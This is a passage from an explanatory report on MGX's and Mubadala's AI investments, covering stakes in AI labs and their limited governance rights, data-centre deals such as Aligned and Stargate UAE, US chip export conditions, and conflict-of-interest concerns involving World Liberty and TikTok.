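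The size of MGX's holding in SpaceX is less clear. MGX held shares in xAI when SpaceX absorbed it, and SpaceX went public in June 2026. At their October meeting, MGX's directors discussed the SpaceX investment and noted that SpaceX's revenue from leasing out computing capacity was growing faster. Two other Abu Dhabi companies, International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi, invested in SpaceX in 2022, according to Fortune (2026), so a figure for "Abu Dhabi's" SpaceX shares may include theirs.

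Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind, uses AI to design drugs. MGX made its first investment in AI drug discovery by joining the company's $2.1 billion round, and then joined the $5 billion round in November. MGX also took part in a $5 billion round for Databricks, which helps businesses build AI applications with their own data.

Most venture capital firms avoid backing direct competitors, because each company worries that its plans will reach the others. MGX's investment chief argues that the AI labs it backs are strong in different markets: OpenAI with consumers, Anthropic with businesses and xAI in robotics. But OpenAI and Anthropic compete hard for the same business customers. A simpler explanation is that MGX wants a share of whichever lab wins, and the labs need so much money that they no longer turn away investors who back their rivals.

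### What rights MGX has in the labs

In a private company, an investor's rights come mostly from the contracts it signs at each funding round. A minority investor can usually expect regular financial information and the option to buy enough new shares to keep its percentage. It may also get a veto over changes that would harm its own class of shares. The largest investors sometimes get a board seat, or an observer who attends meetings without voting. These rights protect the investment but don't let an investor choose which models a lab trains, who may use them or how the lab divides its compute.

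MGX's contracts with the labs are private, but Anthropic's listing made its voting rules public. Anthropic has seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four, and shareholders elect the other three. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a single special share that gives the co-founders 50.1% of the general vote. Holders of Class A shares, the kind sold to the public, split the remaining 49.9%. Anthropic warned these shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

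The shares MGX bought in the offering must be Class A, the only kind Anthropic sold to the public. Its older shares are probably Class A too, since the non-voting Class N shares belong mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google. If so, MGX would have about 1% of the general vote. Neither MGX nor any other outside investor has a reserved board seat. Class A holders could decide a vote only if most of the co-founders failed to agree, because the special share would then follow the split among the public's Class A votes.

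MGX has no obvious way to control the other two labs either. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has had the right to appoint OpenAI's directors since a restructuring in October 2025. Musk controls SpaceX through shares that carry extra votes. MGX is not known to have a board seat at any of the three labs.

### Aligned and the partnership with BlackRock and Microsoft

MGX has more say in its data-centre investments. In September 2024 it formed a partnership with Microsoft, BlackRock and Global Infrastructure Partners, which BlackRock was then buying (BlackRock, 2024). Nvidia and xAI joined in 2025. The group, now called the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), aims to raise $30 billion from investors and borrow up to $70 billion more. Its main outside investors include the Kuwait Investment Authority and Temasek, Singapore's state investor, according to Aletihad. MGX's chief executive, Ahmed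 Yahia Al Idrissi, is AIP's vice-chairman.

AIP's first purchase was Dallas-based Aligned Data Centers. AIP, MGX and GIP agreed in October 2025 to buy the whole company and completed the deal on 21 July 2026. The price of about $40 billion is an enterprise value, which includes Aligned's debts, so the buyers paid less than that for the shares. They also committed $5 billion for expansion, according to Invest with Abu Dhabi's *MGX, AIP and BlackRock's GIP complete acquisition of Aligned Data Centers* (2026).

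MGX invested in Aligned both directly and through AIP. Kruppa and Gardizy reported in *UAE Fund MGX Quietly Becomes One of the Biggest Data Center Financiers* that a single unnamed person familiar with the sale expected MGX to become Aligned's biggest shareholder. Even then, MGX might own less than half of the company. Aligned's American management stayed in place.

Aligned builds data centres and leases them out, so its customers decide what runs inside, as at Crusoe. Al Idrissi told Essaid (2025) that the largest cloud companies accounted for more than 80% of Aligned's business (*MGX, AIP and BlackRock's GIP to acquire Aligned Data Centres*). As an owner, MGX earns a share of the rent and can influence where Aligned builds and how fast it expands.

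### Stargate and the French campus

Stargate is OpenAI's programme to build giant data centres in the United States. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced it in January 2025 with a goal of investing $500 billion over four years. Data Center Dynamics reported that Oracle and MGX together would contribute $7 billion, or 1.4% of the goal. MGX also holds a minority stake in Vantage, which is building sites for Stargate. Al Idrissi has described Stargate as an initiative, not a company, so being a founding partner does not in itself give MGX a share of every site.

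MGX is planning data centres in France with the AI developer Mistral, the state investment bank Bpifrance and Nvidia. The first campus, at Fouju near Paris, was to have a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. In June 2026 the partners announced a second site and raised the possible total to 3 gigawatts across the country. Mistral will get priority access to the computing capacity, Varghese reported, so MGX is mainly the financier here too.

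### Whose 8 gigawatts?

Descriptions of MGX sometimes credit it with more than 8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, a figure that makes sense only as the full combined capacity of companies in which it has invested, including sites they have not yet built. Aligned alone accounts for 6.4 gigawatts of operational and planned capacity. Al Idrissi's list of MGX's infrastructure platforms also includes Vantage, in which MGX has a minority stake, and Khazna, which G42 controls.

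Reports that repeat these capacity figures tend to leave out the word "planned". Middle East AI News' *MGX-led consortium completes $40 billion Aligned buyout* reported that Aligned "operates" more than 6.4 gigawatts, although the figure in the buyers' announcement included planned capacity. Aligned's total was just over 5 gigawatts when the buyers agreed the deal, and the increase could reflect new plans as much as new buildings.

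A fair estimate of MGX's own capacity would count only working sites and multiply each site's capacity by MGX's percentage stake in its owner. That calculation isn't possible from the published figures, but the total must be well below 8 gigawatts. Even the full 8 would be less than 5% of the 170 to 180 gigawatts that Al Idrissi expects the world to need by 2030.

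## What have Mubadala's leaders said about AI, and what part do they play in US–UAE technology deals?

Khaldoon Al Mubarak describes AI as the industry that will follow oil in Abu Dhabi. He argues that the world is short of compute and that the UAE can use American technology to help supply it. He has said much less about AI's dangers. The government, G42 and MGX were the main Emirati parties to the agreements that opened the way for American chips. Mubadala has mostly been a customer, and Al Mubarak seems to have taken part more as a government official than as the head of a fund.

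### Why Abu Dhabi invests in AI

In the Tools and Weapons podcast episode *His Excellency Khaldoon Al Mubarak*, Al Mubarak told Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, at Davos in January 2026 that the UAE should invest in a new technology before that technology destroys an old source of income. He drew this lesson from pearl diving, which the local economy depended on a century ago. The economy crashed when Japanese producers learned to grow pearls artificially, and oil and gas took the place of pearls.

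He said the UAE's advantages are energy and capital. It can produce electricity from gas, sunlight and nuclear power at a competitive price, and its state investors can pay for very large projects. Data centres turn that electricity into AI output, which he compared to a new kind of oil barrel.

The comparison with oil is incomplete because Abu Dhabi owns its oil but has to buy AI processors from American companies, and Washington can block their export. GlobalFoundries can't replace those suppliers because it doesn't make such processors. Energy is also limited. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimated that the AI campus G42 is building in Abu Dhabi could eventually use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand.

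In Abu Dhabi in December 2025, Al Mubarak listed the main steps in the UAE's AI policy, which were the appointment of an AI minister in 2017, the founding of an AI university in 2019, and then the creation of G42 and MGX (Milken Institute, *Michael Milken in Conversation with His Excellency Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak*, 2025). He said "we" established both companies, meaning the country rather than Mubadala, which is natural given his government posts.

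### Is AI overvalued?

At Davos he rejected the idea of a bubble. He said demand was far ahead of supply, and he expected that to last until 2030 or even 2035. He thought data centres, chips and energy were scarce and worth investing in, and he was optimistic about the largest cloud companies. But he was undecided about the valuations of companies that develop AI models.

Within about two months, MGX had co-led funding rounds for Anthropic and OpenAI, with Al Mubarak as its vice-chairman. Despite his doubts, he may have supported both investments because he did not want MGX to miss the rounds, even if he thought the prices were high.

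By November he was more cautious. He told a Semafor event on 16 November that the AI build-out and the wider economy were due for a reset, according to *Mubadala CEO* (Stanciuc, 2026). Asked whether an AI winter was coming, he said it was, but it could be "a nice pleasant winter". He said compute was now the biggest challenge, while energy was not a worry and access to capital was acceptable.

The two interviews are partly compatible, since AI companies' valuations could fall while chips stayed scarce. But within ten months he went from describing an energy shortage to dismissing the problem. He also has an interest in whether compute is scarce, because Mubadala owns part of Crusoe and MGX owns part of Aligned, and both data-centre companies can charge more when it is.

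Mubadala's own difficulties are better evidence of a shortage. Aidan Millar, its head of AI enablement, told Semafor at Abu Dhabi Finance Week that the fund needed more computing power "yesterday". For compliance reasons, Mubadala has to do some of its computing inside the UAE, and spare capacity in Texas would not help with that.

### The United States, China and the rest of Asia

At the November event, Al Mubarak said a country had to choose between the United States and China, and that Abu Dhabi was "betting on the US technology stack", meaning American chips, cloud services and models. Stanciuc reported that he hoped any American government, Republican or Democratic, would be open to partnership. Al Mubarak is also the UAE president's envoy to China, so the choice does not extend to diplomacy.

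It also does not extend to ordinary investment. Carlos Obeid, Mubadala's chief financial officer, spoke in Singapore in October 2026 about putting more money into Asia. *Mubadala to maintain annual investment of $39bn with Asia in focus* (Rahman, 2026) lists China, South Korea, India and Japan among the countries where Mubadala plans to invest more.

Obeid and Al Mubarak can both be right if Mubadala keeps its Chinese investments away from sensitive technology. ION Analytics' *China Sector Avoidance and AI Exposure* described that approach, in which Mubadala avoids some sectors in China and looks for gains from AI elsewhere, including through MGX. In 2025, for example, Mubadala and several partners, including the Chinese logistics company Sinotrans, bought 30% of Loscam, according to Zawya. Loscam supplies pallets across Asia and the Pacific, a business unlikely to worry American officials.

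### AI inside Mubadala, and the little its leaders have said about safety

Al Mubarak is most enthusiastic about Mubadala's own use of AI. Semafor's *Mubadala CEO* (2025) quoted him as saying in Washington in April 2025 that an AI system took part in every investment committee meeting he attended. He said the system had no vote, but Mubadala would decide at some point whether to give it one.

In December he described Maya, a system that helps staff find, analyse and check possible investments. Mubadala had put more than a thousand transactions through it in a year. A newer version simulates a meeting of the investment committee, with an AI agent imitating each member. The simulated committee did not make decisions, "thank God", he said. Mubadala was also building an agent to argue against proposals. He said the benefit was still hard to quantify.

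None of these appearances included a substantial discussion of AI safety, such as the misuse of powerful models or the loss of human control over them. At Davos, Al Mubarak said only that there were risks people had to be careful about, then turned to the benefits for health care. In *Competitiveness is not about size*, Yu (2025) reported Al Mubarak's view that technology was outrunning institutions, markets and regulatory systems, which he gave as a reason for countries to move faster and remove friction.

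He told Milken that managers at a financial institution, which he did not name, had resisted an AI system, citing governance and regulation as obstacles. He said he told them to work it out and refused to attend board meetings until the system was running.

His interviewers have rarely pressed him, so he may have firmer views on safety than he has expressed. Milken is an old friend who has invested alongside Mubadala, and Smith sits with him on G42's board. Mubadala sponsors Semafor, although Semafor said the November interview was not sponsored.

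### Who did what in the American deals

| Date | Deal | Main Emirati parties | Mubadala's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $1.4 trillion investment pledge | UAE government | Al Mubarak joined the White House visit |
| May 2025 | US–UAE AI agreement and Abu Dhabi campus | UAE government, G42 | Al Mubarak showed Trump a model of the site |
| May 2025 | Stargate UAE | G42 | Prospective customer |
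| November 2025 | Export licence for AI chips | G42 | None |
| November 2026 | Four agreements with OpenAI | Abu Dhabi government, the oil company ADNOC, G42 | Customer in one agreement |

Sheikh Tahnoon led the March 2025 visit to Washington. The UAE Embassy's *Tahnoon bin Zayed concludes official visit to Washington* (2025) lists Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick among the officials he met. Lutnick's department decides which foreign buyers get advanced AI chips. An official photograph shows Al Mubarak at the White House with Tahnoon and President Trump.

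After the visit, the UAE committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That averages $140 billion a year, more than three times what Mubadala invested worldwide in 2025. The White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025) named several Emirati investors, including MGX, but not Mubadala.

It gave no breakdown of how the UAE would reach the total. According to Gulf Business' *UAE commits to $1.4tn US investment, White House says*, some of the deals were old, and the only completely new one appeared to be an aluminium smelter. Mubadala and a Dubai state investor jointly own the smelter's developer, Emirates Global Aluminium, so Mubadala's clearest contribution to the pledge was unrelated to AI.

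### The Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE

Trump and Sheikh Mohamed unveiled the AI campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, as part of a new agreement between their governments. The plan was for G42 to build 5 gigawatts of data centres on ten square miles, and for American companies to help operate the campus. The agreement reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

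Al Mubarak told Milken that he had shown Trump a model of the site and that foundation work had begun before the governments signed. He called the whole campus Stargate, but Stargate UAE is only its first gigawatt, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the UAE would also invest in Stargate sites in the United States.

War has since disrupted the plan. Iran began firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours after American and Israeli air strikes in early 2026, and in March it damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. In April its armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. A few months earlier, Al Mubarak had told Milken's audience that safety was one of the country's main attractions.

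The UAE will now probably spread the later phases over several locations, according to sources cited in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Officials were considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned but that the details were under continuous review. The sources' account and G42's may both be accurate, since the sources expected the first phase to stay where it is.

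The first phase costs $30 billion. Its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, and Al Mubarak had predicted the third quarter. In September that capacity was still due later in the year, and the partners do not appear to have announced since then that any of it is running. OpenAI's models already run on chips in the UAE, but those could be in other data centres.

### The chips and their conditions

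The campus can't run without processors, so the export licence may matter more than the agreement. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that on 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. According to Al Mubarak, the entire region had no more than 10,000 AI chips in operation at the time.

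G42 has to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the U.S. Department of Commerce monitors its compliance, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The statement did not set out the requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) discussed making them public as part of a clear roadmap for exports to the Gulf. Publishing them would also let outsiders judge whether the safeguards are as strict as officials say.

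### OpenAI's agreements in November 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited Abu Dhabi in November 2026 for the signing of four agreements. Under one, Mubadala will work with OpenAI and G42's subsidiary Inception42 to use AI to analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risks. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) does not mention Mubadala buying OpenAI shares. MGX's stake in OpenAI is separate.

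ADNOC signed a similar agreement for its oil and gas operations. The Abu Dhabi government is translating some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that the systems can help officials check permit applications. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a pilot was already running on food imports, with officials making the final decisions. Inception42 also agreed to spend five years helping OpenAI bring its models to businesses, schools and government offices.

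G42 gained the most from these agreements. Its subsidiary is a party to three of the four, and large Emirati organisations, including Mubadala, will usually get OpenAI's technology through the subsidiary.

### Could American technology reach China through the UAE?

In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42, citing its dealings with Chinese companies such as Huawei. G42 denied wrongdoing. It had already said it was phasing out Chinese equipment, and it soon announced that it had sold its investments in Chinese companies, including a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

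Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 followed in April 2024. The two companies signed a binding assurance agreement, developed with both governments, to meet security standards for the technology they shared. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. Some members of Congress were not satisfied, and in July two Republican committee chairmen asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's links to China.

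Technology could leak in several ways. Someone could ship chips onward to China, though inspectors can check for missing chips by counting the machines in a known building. A Chinese company could rent the chips over the internet through a front company, without any chips crossing a border. Engineers could also pass on what they had learned. To prevent such renting, the 2025 agreement requires checks on customers' identities, and the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, The Straits Times reported. These promises are substantial, but their value depends on inspections whose results aren't public.

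A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets the same problem. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule should change little for the Abu Dhabi campus, because the UAE already needed US permission for such chips and the campus is allowed to serve only approved providers. It could matter more to other Emirati data centres if they have Chinese customers.

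### Binance, World Liberty and TikTok

The other main criticism is that the president's family made money from Emirati investors while his administration was deciding whether the UAE could have chips. In March 2025 MGX announced it would buy a minority stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance for $2 billion. On 1 May a co-founder of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company partly owned by the Trump family, said MGX would pay with World Liberty's stablecoin. This is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for one dollar.

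The issuer invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn World Liberty about $80 million a year for as long as the coins stayed in circulation. Two weeks after the announcement, Trump was in Abu Dhabi to unveil the campus.

The Wall Street Journal reported a more direct connection in January 2026. Four days before Trump's inauguration in 2025, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The public did not yet know about the purchase when the Commerce Department approved G42's chips.

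World Liberty said that Trump had no part in the sale and that the sale had nothing to do with chips. Trump said he did not know about the investment and that his sons handled the business. The New York Times investigated the Binance payment and the chip agreement in 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other. Even without such a bargain, there is a conflict of interest when the president's family profits from a foreign official whose companies need a decision from the president's government.

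The TikTok deal raised a related concern. An American law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's US business and left the president to judge whether a sale met that requirement. When the deal closed in January 2026, MGX received 15% of the new joint venture, the same share as Oracle and Silver Lake. Critics saw this as a favour to a business partner of the president's family. In the deal's defence, MGX holds only a minority stake, most of the directors are American, and Oracle oversees the security of users' data.

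No public evidence shows that Al Mubarak or Mubadala chose the stablecoin, bought into World Liberty or negotiated the TikTok deal. Al Mubarak was vice-chairman of MGX throughout, so he may well have known about the Binance and TikTok investments. Some of the capital Mubadala committed to MGX in 2025 may have helped pay for the Binance stake, but that would not mean Mubadala knew which currency MGX would use.
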